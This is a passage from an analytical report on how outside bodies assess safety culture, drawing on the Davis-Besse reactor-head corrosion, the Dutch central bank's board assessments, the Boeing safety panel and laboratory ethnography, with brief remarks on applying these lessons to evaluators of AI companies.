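The water that cools the reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction. The reactor's lid, or vessel head, is made of carbon steel and weighs 80 tons. About 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through it and hold the rods that control the reaction. If a nozzle cracks, cooling water seeps out. Engineers expected this water to flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which do little harm. But tests had shown that acid that stays wet can corrode steel at about four inches a year, even when the leak is too small for a plant's instruments to measure. Some people at the NRC knew of these tests, but most did not.

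In August 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks, NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC drafted an order to close the plant but agreed to a shutdown in mid-February. During repairs in March 2002, a nozzle tipped sideways as workers withdrew a machine from it, which could not have happened if the steel around it had been solid. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a hole the size of a pineapple beside the nozzle. Only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had started to bulge.

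If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head gave way. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

There had been signs of a leak for years.

| Sign | What changed | What FirstEnergy did |
|---|---|---|
| Water leaking from an unknown source | About 0.06 gallons a minute until 1998, then as much as 0.8, then 0.15 to 0.25 after a repair in 1999 | Repaired a relief valve but did not trace the rest |
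| Boric acid on the air coolers | Staff had seldom cleaned them before 1998, then did so 28 times by May 2001 | Made the cleaning routine |
| Clogged filters in the radiation monitors | Filters that had lasted a month sometimes lasted a day, and from May 1999 they collected rust | Moved the sampling points and installed extra air filters |
| Boric acid on the vessel head | Staff found deposits in 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Blamed leaking joints above the head and left some of the acid in place |

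The clogged monitors could have forced the plant to shut down because its licence required working leak detectors. FirstEnergy asked the NRC to relax the requirement, and the NRC agreed in November 1999.

From April 2000 NRC rated plants on a colour scale from green, the best, through white and yellow to red, and Davis-Besse received only green until the discovery. In 2000 FirstEnergy's own quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head, although it still had acid on it. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* records that the auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head or the videotapes of it.

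### Why the inspectors on site did not act

A resident inspector works at a plant permanently and is allowed to walk around it, read its internal reports and talk to its staff. By the spring of 2000, the inspectors at Davis-Besse knew enough, or nearly enough, to work out that the nozzles were leaking. They knew that water was escaping from an unknown source, that steel was corroding somewhere, and that staff had found acid on the head at three refuelling shutdowns in a row. NRC's task force concluded that nobody had put these facts together.

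The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits at the start of the 2000 shutdown but did not tell a supervisor or investigate. The plant's report described about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits, up to an inch and a half thick, and included photographs. The inspector later remembered a modest amount of white crystals. A year before the shutdown, after acid had corroded parts of a valve, the inspector had reviewed the plant's programme for controlling acid and thought it was good, so the inspector expected staff to deal with the head properly.

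GAO interviewed both resident inspectors. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown the photographs to one of them. That inspector did not recall being shown the photographs, but said they would not have seemed significant at the time. The other would have assumed that the company would clean the head before restarting.

The inspectors lacked what Collins calls relational knowledge, since a colleague could simply have told them that a red-brown colour meant the acid was eating steel. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had any training in acid corrosion. But telling them might not have been enough. FirstEnergy had taught its own technical staff what the colour meant and tested them on it, and some still missed its significance.

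The inspectors were also short of time. For about a year from November 1998, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. In 1999, the year the filters clogged most often, NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant, 44% less than the regional average of 2,558 for single-reactor plants. The regional office was busy with three other plants that had been shut for long periods, and it gave Davis-Besse less attention because the plant had good ratings. This reduced attention made it less likely that anyone would discover the ratings were wrong.

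Some of what the residents noticed did not reach their managers. Five inspection reports in a row in 1999 discussed the leak or its effects, but the summary that managers used to rate the plant took only two entries from them. Both entries praised FirstEnergy's efforts, and the summary left out the rust. The leak also looked acceptable under NRC's written limit, which allowed the plant to lose one gallon a minute from unknown sources, because the plant was losing a quarter of that or less. The increase in the leak was more informative than its size, since even after the repair it was at least two and a half times as large as before.

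The report on the reactor head is easier to pick out now than it was in 2000, because plants like Davis-Besse produce several hundred problem reports a month and inspectors can follow up only a few. Nevertheless, Bell (2004) notes in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that NRC's staff accepted that its work during the 2000 shutdown showed an "institutional failure".

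### The assessment before restart

As part of its plan to reopen the plant, FirstEnergy promised an independent evaluation of its safety culture. The results are in Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). Sonja Haber, a psychologist who had studied nuclear organisations for about 15 years, led four consultants on site for about two weeks in February 2003, and two more reviewed the report.

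The team first read about 30 documents, including organisation charts, improvement plans, an earlier staff survey and the investigations into the corrosion. It used these, along with some early interviews and observation, to work out what each department did, how information moved between departments and who held the key positions. It then chose 11 kinds of behaviour to study, such as communication, attention to safety, and how people identify and resolve problems.

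The team then invited all 830 permanent staff at the plant to take the survey, and 661 of them (80%) did. This response rate was much higher than the Dutch helicopter squadron's 41%.

The team chose interviewees by job position, so managers did not nominate talkative or loyal employees. The team does not explain in its report how it chose the positions. It requested 96 interviews and held 88, each lasting about an hour, with questions from a standard bank. Six of the eight people it could not see worked in Operations. The interviews were therefore weakest on that department, which runs the reactor and whose evidence mattered most.

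Each interviewee also filled in rating scales for four of the 11 behaviours, which produced about 330 ratings, or roughly 30 per behaviour. Points along each scale were labelled with descriptions of conduct. For communication, a low point might read "departments learn of each other's work when something goes wrong", and a high point "departments share their plans before work starts". Two people who give the same rating then have roughly the same conduct in mind, which isn't true of a scale that runs from "poor" to "excellent".

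Finally, the team used checklists to record what people did in more than 50 meetings and other activities. These included shift handovers in the control room, managers' meetings, a briefing before a heavy lift, and the lift itself.

Haber's team judged the plant against five characteristics of a good safety culture published by the IAEA's advisers, including clear accountability and a habit of learning. It found that none was yet clearly evident throughout the plant. Managers thought the organisation valued attention to safety more than other staff thought it did. Many employees thought senior managers had not accepted responsibility for the corrosion. The plant had more than 1,400 problem reports that its work schedule did not cover. Its injury statistics were good but excluded contractors, who often did the most dangerous jobs.

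The team also reported strengths. FirstEnergy had paid for everything the plant's managers requested for the restart, and the team saw several cautious decisions about equipment. Most staff said they had never had difficulty raising problems, only getting them resolved. This fits the plant's history, because staff had reported the acid on the head at each of three shutdowns.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group, disputes how free staff were to raise concerns, and lists Davis-Besse among plants where managers had ignored workers or even retaliated against them. NRC inspectors had commented favourably on that freedom in February 2001. The task force later learned that an employee had taken a concern about the cleaning of the head to the plant's ombudsman in 2000, who apparently never processed it. That employee spoke up without result, which is closer to what staff told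 Haber's team. But the team could not survey people who had already left, and they may have had worse experiences.

### A finding that needed several methods

Triangulation means using several methods to check one another. The team's finding on whether staff would challenge their managers shows why it can be worth the effort.

| Evidence | What the team learned | What this left open |
|---|---|---|
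| Interviews with staff | Most said they had always been able to raise problems | Whether they would contradict a senior manager in person |
| Plant records | Staff were filing more problem reports, some of them critical of management | Whether they had become more confident or were responding to a campaign for more reports |
| Observation of meetings | Junior people rarely offered information or questioned assumptions, and people exchanged more when senior managers were absent | Why they held back |
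| Interviews with senior managers | They thought that managers at the plant did not know how to make decisions | Whether their subordinates were aware of this view |

The interviews and records suggest that people at the plant spoke freely, but the meetings point the other way. Together they suggest that staff would report a fault on a form but were reluctant to argue with a senior manager in the room. Many employees also told the team that they knew senior managers had a low opinion of them, and that this was undermining their confidence. To correct this, a plant would need to change how its managers ran meetings, and another reporting form would not help.

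The evidence from the meetings is limited because the team does not say how many it watched with senior managers present and how many without. The meetings without senior managers may also have dealt with less contentious business.

Performance, Safety, and Health Associates argue that agreement between methods makes a result more valid, but this is true only if the methods could have gone wrong in different ways. The survey, interviews and rating scales all recorded what the same workforce thought, and the interviewees also supplied the ratings. If everyone at the plant had shared a mistaken assumption, all three would have reproduced it. Only the observations and documents could have revealed the mistake, so they added more to the validity of the result than their share of the effort would suggest.

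### Whether the team found what it expected

By February 2003 everyone at Davis-Besse had heard that the plant's culture was bad. The consultants had read the investigations before they arrived, and may have noticed silences in meetings because they expected them. They were also studying a plant in crisis. Some staff had worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for six months or more. Most training had stopped, and almost all the managers were new. Some of what the team found may have been a result of the corrosion rather than a cause.

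Haber's team anticipated part of this objection. It called its work a snapshot but argued that cultural beliefs do not change quickly. It could also show that it had not designed its method to explain this failure. In *Influence of Organizational Factors on Safety* (1990), published twelve years before anyone found the hole, Haber, Meclay and Crouch had set out to measure how management affects safety at nuclear plants. Canada's regulator and two plants in Spain had since used a version of the method.

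Comparison with other plants is the best answer to the concern that the assessment's findings reflect hindsight. Davis-Besse's overall survey score for attention to safety was high, which is not what someone looking for a bad culture would expect. But there was a gap between managers and other staff, which the team said was not typical of other nuclear plants that had taken the same survey. Hindsight cannot easily produce such a gap, because the staff filled in the forms themselves and the comparison data came from other plants.

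The observations and interviews are harder to defend, because the consultants had to interpret them and already knew what had happened. A fairer test would be to send assessors to several plants without telling them which one had hidden a serious fault, and see whether they could identify it. The Davis-Besse assessment shows that the method can produce a usefully detailed description of a troubled plant, but it doesn't show that the method would have revealed the trouble in 2000.

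### Overseeing culture without regulating it

The NRC's first response to the corrosion was mostly technical. It required more thorough examinations of vessel heads and taught its inspectors about boric acid. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page lists 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two.

NRC was much more reluctant to judge culture. Its advisory committee on reactor safety argued in 2003 that broader evaluations of safety culture, including staff attitudes, "belong to the industry". When GAO recommended that NRC develop a way to detect early signs of declining safety, NRC objected that this "crosses over to a management function". GAO replied that NRC would be analysing data on an operator's performance, not telling the operator how to run the plant.

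NRC's worry is reasonable, because a regulator that prescribes how managers should lead becomes partly responsible for the results, and operators learn to display whatever attitudes it rewards. But GAO's distinction is workable, because an inspector can count the known faults a plant has left unrepaired for more than a year without judging its managers' values. NRC's own task force had recommended guidance on inspecting long-standing problems and postponed modifications, which is close to what GAO wanted.

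NRC went further at Davis-Besse itself. Its special inspection in 2003 included two specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures (NRC, 2004). When it approved the restart in March 2004, it ordered FirstEnergy to commission outside assessments of the plant's culture every year for five years. Bezilla (2008) sent NRC one of the later assessments in *Submittal of the 2007 Organizational Safety Culture and Safety Conscious Work Environment*.

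In 2006 NRC extended a milder version of this arrangement to all plants. Inspectors would still look for faults in equipment and procedures, but would also record whether a weakness such as poor decision-making or slow repairs had contributed to each fault. NRC could ask the operator for an independent assessment of its culture if the same weakness kept appearing, or if the plant's rating fell and the operator had overlooked the part culture played. For plants with the most serious problems, NRC expected an assessment by people from outside the company and would also do its own evaluation of the culture.

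NRC followed this in 2011 with a policy statement defining safety culture as the values and behaviour that result from a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals" to put safety before competing goals. The statement sets out what NRC expects of operators, but it is not a regulation, so NRC cannot penalise a plant for having a poor culture. It can act on a fault and then examine whether the culture contributed to it.

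This approach gives an operator something definite to dispute and keeps inspectors from marking a plant down on an impression. But it depends on someone first recognising and recording a fault. Davis-Besse received many green findings under the new ratings, but none concerned the leak or the control of boric acid. If the 2006 rules had been in force in 2000, the acid on the head would probably not have led NRC to ask for an assessment.

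### What an inspector gains by staying

Keeping inspectors permanently on site is a very good way to learn what is going on at a plant. In 2007 NRC learned from its residents at Davis-Besse about an analysis that bore on its own conclusions. FirstEnergy had commissioned the analysis for an insurance dispute, and it suggested that the hole could have formed in a few weeks. NRC's inspection team had thought that the corrosion went unnoticed for at least four years. FirstEnergy had a financial interest in the answer, and the rust on the filters in 1999 counts against the shorter estimate, although that rust could have come from other steel in the building that acid was also corroding.

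Inspectors who work at a plant every day may still misunderstand what they see, and they can get used to unusual things. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse repeatedly saw the coolers being cleaned, and each time the staff they worked alongside had a plausible explanation. NRC knew that inspectors might lose their detachment, and partly for that reason it expected senior regional managers to visit each plant at least every two years. None visited Davis-Besse in 1998, and the managers responsible for the residents' division did not go there between July 1999 and February 2002.

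Even a permanent inspector doesn't go everywhere. Davis-Besse's resident inspectors entered the reactor building seven times during each of the 1998 and 2000 refuelling shutdowns, while inspectors at another plant made 16 visits during one shutdown. Evaluators who spend a few months inside an AI company could similarly miss the meetings and records that matter if nobody points them out.

Haber's consultants had far less time at the plant than the resident inspectors, but they arrived with a list of behaviours to look for and results from other plants for comparison. They probably would not have found the hole, because their method did not include examining steel. If a team like theirs had visited in 2000, it might have learned that staff reported faults which nobody resolved. A resident inspector could then have asked for the oldest unresolved reports, which had mentioned the acid on the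 vessel head since 1996.

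## The Dutch central bank and the Boeing expert panel, two outside bodies with a mandate to examine culture

The operator of the Davis-Besse plant commissioned the consultants who assessed its culture, and the regulator was reluctant to judge culture itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, hired psychologists and sent them into the boardrooms of the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. In 2020, the US Congress ordered a one-time outside review of Boeing's safety culture, which an expert panel began in 2023. Both examinations had a legal basis, so neither required an invitation from the company.

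### Why a central bank hired psychologists

DNB concluded from the crisis that a bank with good figures and a sensible structure could still get into trouble because of how its leaders behaved. *The next step* (Nuijts) dates the start of DNB's department for behaviour and culture to November 2010. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes how two DNB employees first spent seven months reading research on organisations. DNB then recruited four organisational psychologists, two change management specialists and two lawyers.

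Dutch law requires banks to organise themselves so as to ensure controlled and sound operations. It doesn't mention dominant chief executives or timid boards, but European guidelines add that directors who oversee the executives must be ready and able to challenge them. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 book for other regulators, argues that supervisors must study how a board works together to tell whether its directors challenge executives.

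The book adapts Schein's three levels of culture into an iceberg model. Behaviour is the visible part, where DNB looks mainly at how people make decisions, lead and communicate. Group dynamics, such as rivalry or distrust between directors, lie below the surface. Mindset, DNB's name for Schein's basic assumptions, is at the bottom.

### One assessment from start to finish

DNB chooses most of the institutions it examines because it already has concerns about them. In one case, a mid-sized institution kept breaking rules, and neither a fine nor a stronger position for its risk managers made much difference. Its day-to-day supervisors asked the psychologists for help because they felt they were missing something about how people there behaved.

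The team first reads about the institution's business, structure and staff surveys. It forms a hypothesis, for example that the supervisory board is too weak to restrain the executives, and picks one important decision to study, such as a merger. Asking directors about a particular merger makes it harder for them to answer with general statements about openness. The team then meets the board in person to explain what it will do.

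DNB next reads the minutes and analyses behind the chosen decision and asks each director to complete a self-assessment. Some directors have instead sent a CV or a letter saying they did not understand the questions, but DNB usually insists on an answer.

Interviews are the core of the method. The interviewer asks what the person's formal role in the decision was, what they actually did, and why. Interviewers also listen for recurring words. On one board the word was "respect", so the team asked every director what it meant. It concluded that the directors were still getting to know each other and that politeness kept them from criticising each other plainly. The team may also survey employees at all levels to see whether junior staff and senior leaders share the same view.

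Late in the assessment, two supervisors sit in on a board meeting. They record who speaks, how often, and whether anyone takes notice. At one meeting, the chief executive and the finance director whispered while the chairman spoke, and another director stared at the ceiling and out of the window. The supervisors suspected a lack of trust, and every board member later admitted it.

Bankers disagree about how much such a visit can reveal. One told Conley and colleagues that the supervisors, who had watched a three-hour meeting, thought a truly domineering chief executive could keep up an act for only half an hour. But another banker, a chief executive, said that colleagues behaved strangely in front of the visitors, and that the board settled its disagreements beforehand in case DNB mistook them for dysfunction. That could backfire, because DNB also sees a lack of open disagreement as a warning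 sign.

Each interviewer first sorts their findings alone. The team then compares them and accepts a pattern only if several methods support it. Supervisors from outside the team, including some from the Dutch markets regulator, question the findings before and after the team settles on a rating. A red rating means that change is needed immediately, orange that it is needed over a longer period, and green that none is needed.

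Requiring several methods to produce the same finding protects a bank from being judged on one bitter interview. But it could also lead DNB to discard useful contradictions, like the one between interviews and meetings at Davis-Besse.

The Dutch central bank (DNB) gives its verdict in what it calls a "challenging dialogue" with the board, because it thinks a written report is less likely to change behaviour. The board has to work out its own remedy, and DNB later checks whether behaviour has changed.

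### When a bank disputes the verdict

Bankers often asked Conley and colleagues what DNB was looking for. Officially, DNB only identifies risks and does not rate cultures as good or bad. A consultant to the industry considered this position tactful but untrue. In the consultant's view, DNB clearly dislikes dominant chief executives, but no law forbids them, so it describes what it sees and then pressures the bank.

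DNB can reasonably defend its reliance on people's perceptions, because people act on what they believe. If directors think the chief executive punishes dissent, they will keep quiet even if they are wrong. The interviews are therefore good evidence about why nobody objected to a merger, but weaker evidence that the chief executive is to blame.

DNB can also show a board how the problem affected the decision it studied. For instance, if the risk department first saw the merger plan two days before the vote, the directors can dispute what this implies about their culture but not that it happened.

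The method's treatment of denial is more troubling. The book assigns a red rating when a board cannot question its own beliefs and does not recognise its risky behaviour, so a board that disputes the finding may appear to confirm it. But a board that DNB had misjudged would dispute it too. Denial would count against a board only if boards with a real problem denied it more often than boards without one, and DNB gives no evidence that they do. It would be fairer to set the rating before the board responds and use the response only to decide how to follow up.

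### What DNB found, and whether it helped

By 2015 DNB had carried out just over 50 assessments, and more than half of the boards had serious problems with their culture. DNB had chosen many of these boards because it suspected problems, so the proportion may not hold for Dutch financial boards in general. FINSIA, a professional body for finance in Australasia, later put the total at about 100 assessments by a team of 13.

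DNB reported in the book that supervisory boards had begun to hold executives to account for culture, and that a few board members had lost their jobs. An outside consultancy interviewed directors at nine institutions, along with experts and officials, and found them largely positive about the method. Their approval shows that the people being examined tolerate the method, which matters because the regulator needs them to talk, but it doesn't show that any bank became safer. Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, bankers and advisers, and judged the tangible effect "unproven". They also doubted that the method would work as well in larger banking systems with a different business culture.

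DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews assessments of 19 banks since 2015, nine of them foreign. Most had improved how they made decisions, for instance by sharing information earlier and recording the views of risk and compliance staff. Employees at about half of the banks saw senior managers as role models. But about half of the banks overrated their own risk culture, and these left even less room for critical discussion than the others.

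DNB had examined some banks more than once. At one, the directors had started to reflect on their own part in the bank's problems, but under pressure they still rushed into action without understanding the cause. People there also felt that DNB misunderstood them. The repeat visits are the best evidence that behaviour can change under supervision, but DNB gave the advice and also judged whether it had worked. It had no comparison group of similar banks it had left alone, and it acknowledges that public expectations of banks had risen over the same period.

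In the review, DNB criticises banks for rushing to fix symptoms, but admits that its own detailed questions and demands may encourage them to do so. An AI company given 50 findings by an auditor could likewise close each one quickly without asking why they all arose.

### The Boeing panel's mandate and evidence

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 led Congress to pass the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. The act ordered a panel of experts to review companies that certify parts of their own large passenger aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). More than 1,000 Boeing employees, known as unit members, do this work. They approve designs and witness tests for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries.

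Congress asked the panel to judge whether Boeing's procedures fostered a safety culture, whether the company had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities", and whether it could make sound decisions in the work the FAA had delegated to it. The panel first met in March 2023 and reported in February 2024.

The panel used an international aviation manual as its main standard for safety culture, and also compared Boeing's results with the company's own stated objectives. Using the company's objectives partly avoids DNB's difficulty, because a company can hardly accuse an assessor of inventing a standard that the company set itself. But a company can change its objectives. In August 2023, while the panel was working, Boeing revised its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", which is harder to test.

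The panel's evidence, as described in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came from three sources.

| Source | Amount | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | More than 4,000 pages from Boeing, including over 100 procedures and policies | Panel members had to ask for them through two Boeing contacts and could not use assistants to read them |
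| Surveys | Seven, which Boeing and two unions had already carried out | The panel did not choose the questions |
| Interviews | More than 250, each at least an hour long, over 11 weeks | The total includes FAA staff, and the panel does not say how many worked for Boeing |

Boeing had an interest in good results and the unions may have had an interest in bad ones, so a finding that appeared in both surveys would be fairly convincing. But the panel mostly describes its results with words such as "many" and "a majority", so readers cannot tell how widespread each problem was.

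### Good procedures that employees did not trust

The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected international and FAA requirements, but that many employees did not know the procedures' purpose or their own role in them. The panel also saw a "disconnect" between senior management and workers, which an Associated Press report led with (Koenig, 2024). Boeing also kept changing the documents, and when it revised its main safety management manual between 2022 and 2023, its only explanation of the changes was "Major Rewrite".

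The finding that most of the employees interviewed had little grasp of terms such as "just culture" (treating honest mistakes fairly) is weaker evidence than it sounds. A mechanic can report every fault without knowing the term, and some employees could describe everyday activities that fitted it.

In 2019, Boeing set up Speak Up, an online system for reporting concerns confidentially. The expert panel found that employees doubted it would keep them anonymous, did not always hear what had happened to their reports, and preferred to tell their manager. Some employees hesitated to report anything because the managers who decided on pay and promotion might also have to investigate reports from their own part of the company.

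The panel acknowledged that raising concerns with a manager may work well, but it could not verify that managers recorded them or that anyone resolved them. Boeing's formal system therefore missed much of what employees reported, and an auditor who counted Speak Up reports would have learned little about how often people raised concerns. The panel recommended that Boeing record and track concerns that employees raise informally, which would let employees keep reporting in the way they trusted and give an auditor records to check.

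Boeing had moved unit members into a separate reporting structure to protect them from pressure, and the panel thought this had helped. But they still had a particular reason to be careful, because Boeing could retaliate through salaries and the rankings it used for furloughs. Some engineers also had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones.

Some of the panel's evidence did not depend on what anyone told it. Boeing measured its safety training by how many people completed it, not by what they learned. Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual bonus award in 2022. The panel asked for data on whether Boeing's measures to protect the unit members' judgement were working. Boeing provided none, and the panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring those measures.

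The panel made 53 recommendations and asked Boeing to draw up an action plan within six months. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all of them: 44 for Boeing, seven for itself and two for both. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) also says the agency was tracking the completion of each one. Tracking completion has the same weakness as counting completed training courses. Boeing could explain Speak Up's anonymity to every employee, and the FAA could mark that recommendation complete, without employees trusting the system any more. Asking the same questions again at the same sites would be a better test. The FAA is also an awkward judge of the result, because the panel had heard of cases in which FAA managers overruled their own oversight staff without consulting them.

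### What a legal mandate secures

| | DNB | Boeing panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Continuing supervision, with formal measures if a bank does not act | One review, with recommendations to the FAA |
| Interviewees | Mainly directors, plus some staff and heads of control functions | From line workers to senior executives and a board member |
| Expertise | Psychologists, with lawyers and financial supervisors | Included NASA specialists in human factors and safety culture, and FAA staff |
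| Protection for those who speak | Relies mainly on building trust | Does not describe any special protection |
| Publication | Confidential reports to each institution, and anonymous summaries for the public | A public report that names Boeing but omits its proprietary information |

A mandate gives assessors access and can let them return. METR had only Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic dropped one planned check partway through. DNB's assessments are mandatory, so a bank could not easily do the same. DNB can also return a year later to see whether a promised change has lasted, while the Boeing panel had no standing role that would let it do this. Anyone drafting a law to put government evaluators inside AI companies would need to decide whether the evaluators could return for such follow-up checks.

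The Boeing case shows that a mandate does not by itself settle how employees are chosen for interviews or protected when they speak. Although Congress had ordered the review, the panel members signed a non-disclosure agreement with Boeing before their first meetings. The agreement protected Boeing's information but not the employees who spoke. Boeing also arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. In describing its methods, the panel does not say who chose the interviewees. If Boeing did, the employees with the worst experiences may have been missing. Even under these conditions, employees told the panel that they feared retaliation.

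No law can make people candid. One director described a bank's relationship with DNB as "charged", and DNB says people reveal little until they trust the interviewer, though many end up telling its staff more than they intended. That may help the assessment but harm the employee, since colleagues on a board of six can probably guess who made an unnamed remark.

DNB's confidentiality probably helps it get honest answers but also prevents outsiders from checking its work. DNB does not publish detailed case studies, and its management refused to let Conley and colleagues quote its staff. Boeing's employees, customers and competitors could all read the panel's findings, and the Senate Commerce Committee heard from three experts about them. An AI regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing its findings about a named company and keeping interview records confidential.

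Whom each body interviews also determines what it can find. Several bankers told Conley and colleagues that DNB looked too much at the top, and one called middle managers the most important agents of change in a bank. A DNB team at Boeing might have described the boardroom well without learning that engineers still reported to their old supervisors. The Boeing panel interviewed people at every level but did not describe watching them make decisions, so it knew more about employees' fears than about what happened when one of them objected.

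### Whether two teams would agree

A company can dismiss a finding about its culture as subjective, an objection that is stronger against some findings than others. Another team could read Boeing's manual and confirm that it gave no useful account of its changes. That team would find it harder to confirm the panel's view that Boeing gave "little or no attention" to seeking and listening, which rested partly on how few questions employees asked the panel. Some panel members thought employees saw the interviews as an audit, which may have discouraged them from asking questions.

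In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, DNB's chair of supervision, Steven Maijoor, is wary of focusing too much on culture and prefers to talk about behaviour and governance. Observers can more easily agree on who spoke at a meeting than on what the board believes. But supervisors still have to interpret the behaviour they see, such as whether a director was quiet out of fear, boredom or satisfaction with the plan.

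The direct way to test for subjectivity is to have two teams assess the same organisation separately and compare their conclusions. Neither DNB's description of its method nor the Boeing panel's report includes such a test. DNB's peer challenge is a useful safeguard but a poor substitute, because the challengers work from evidence the first team collected. They can question how the team interpreted an interview, but they cannot know what directors the team did not interview would have said.

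A test would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two teams each conclude that 55% of boards have a serious problem. If they made these judgements at random, they would still agree about 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Statisticians therefore use kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the teams agreed on 80% of boards, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.6. That would be respectable, but for one board in five the verdict would still depend on which team assessed it.

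DNB could run a simple version of this test without visiting more banks. It already sends two supervisors to each board meeting, and they could write down their conclusions separately before discussing them. It could also give a second team the interview notes from a finished assessment, with the rating removed. This would test only how the teams interpret evidence, not how they gather it, but if a second team interviewed the same directors, the directors would have rehearsed their answers. DNB tried a numerical measure in an early pilot and dropped it. Its staff thought that judging culture required broad principles and that fixed measures would encourage box-ticking. But assessors can use their judgement freely and still record how often they agree.

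Two teams with the same training could also agree and both be wrong. To find out whether a red rating predicts trouble, DNB would have to compare what later happened to banks with different ratings. But DNB presses red-rated banks to change, so if a bank then stays out of trouble, nobody can tell whether the changes prevented it or the rating was wrong. The orange ratings might be more informative, because DNB gives those banks longer to act, and some will have got into trouble before they changed anything.

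## Ethnography in a laboratory, a space agency and hospitals

DNB and the Boeing panel relied heavily on interviews, whereas ethnographers mainly watch. They join a group for months or years, follow its members through ordinary working days, and see what they do when nothing important seems to be at stake.

### How an ethnographer works

Ethnographers write field notes the same day, recording who did what, in what order, and whose words the notes use. They often leave formal interviews until they know the place, so that they can ask about incidents that they and the interviewee both saw. They then compare what the written rule requires, what people say they do, and what people did.

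Ethnographers also look for cases that don't fit their interpretation and revise it to account for them. Sociologists call this analytic induction, and Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes it as "nothing more nor less than learning by mistake". Suppose an ethnographer at an AI company notices testers rerunning evaluations in which answers break off early, and concludes that the team puts accuracy first. The ethnographer then searches the notes for exceptions and finds three broken-off answers that nobody rechecked, all from the week before a launch. A better interpretation is that the team reruns doubtful tests when it has time.

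A long stay is not enough without this kind of comparison. If the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had had notes comparing all 28 cleanings of the air coolers, they might have asked a question that no single cleaning prompted.

### Seventeen months in a laboratory

*Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) describes a workplace where, as in an AI company, the people who have to follow the safety rules know more about their materials than the people who wrote the rules. Joelle Evans did the fieldwork at an American university, in a laboratory of about 40 people that the paper calls Med Laboratory. Its scientists studied cancer and blood diseases, and worked with radioactive materials, toxic chemicals and a virus that could infect anyone whose skin it penetrated.

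Evans spent about two and a half days a week in the laboratory for 17 months, or roughly 180 days. She took the safety training, attended inspections and team lunches, and followed individual scientists for one to three days at a time. New members learn by following experienced colleagues, so nobody found it odd when she asked how they protected themselves. After several months she began interviewing, and held 33 interviews with 30 people.

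The two researchers picked out 230 events involving hazardous materials, which Evans had seen or heard about, and found 33 recurring safety practices in them. They compared each practice with the text of the regulations, so they did not have to rely on the scientists' account of what the law required.

The regulations dealt mainly with threats to people's bodies and to the environment. The scientists worried about both, but also about contaminating their experiments and losing their colleagues' trust. How strictly they followed a practice depended on how many of these four things it protected.

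| How members treated the practice | Number of practices | What it protected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had to follow it | 15 | All four | Signing the log for radioactive materials |
| Experienced members decided case by case | 6 | One to three of the four | Wearing a laboratory coat |
| Members had worked it out themselves, with no detailed regulation | 9 | Two or three of the four | Uncapping and recapping tubes quickly to limit toxic vapour |
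| Members followed it mainly for inspections | 3 | One of the four | Keeping the top 18 inches below the ceiling clear |

One incident shows why the scientists cared about the log. A postdoctoral researcher, Praveet, found liquid in a laboratory oven that he had bought with his own grant and let others use. A Geiger counter showed that the spill and two unlabelled tubes beside it were radioactive. By law, anyone who uses radioactive material must record the amount in the log and confirm that they have checked themselves and their equipment. Praveet went to the log to find out who was responsible, but the last entry was his own.

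He emailed the whole laboratory, asked the person responsible to come forward, and said he would otherwise raise it at the next day's meeting. Some members wondered whether the laboratory was still safe, and several started wearing radiation badges for work that didn't require them. The person eventually owned up, was lectured by the senior scientist, Walter, and had to repeat the radiation training. Walter thought the amount of radiation was low and was more upset by the carelessness.

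The log exists so that the university and the authorities can account for radioactive material. The scientists enforced it because it also let them hold one another to account. An inspector who read the log that week would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the log looks the same whether someone used material without recording it or no one used any.

The regulations required a laboratory coat for most tasks, but experienced scientists wore one only for work they considered especially dangerous, so colleagues took a coat as a warning to keep their distance. Newcomers, who could not yet tell which materials were dangerous, often wore coats all the time and were teased for it. An auditor who counted coats would correctly report that many people were breaking the rule, but would miss that scientists were using coats as warnings.

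Evans and Silbey are rather generous to this custom. They argue that the scientists generally embraced the substance of the regulations even when they ignored the letter, producing a resilient local form of safety. But an unsafe group might also mock people for wearing protective clothing, and Evans and Silbey give no injury or exposure figures that would show whether this group was safe. Spills are another reason for doubt. Members often cleaned them up without calling the university's safety staff, partly because a call would expose whoever had caused the spill as incompetent. This spared colleagues an interruption but kept the safety office from learning how often spills happened.

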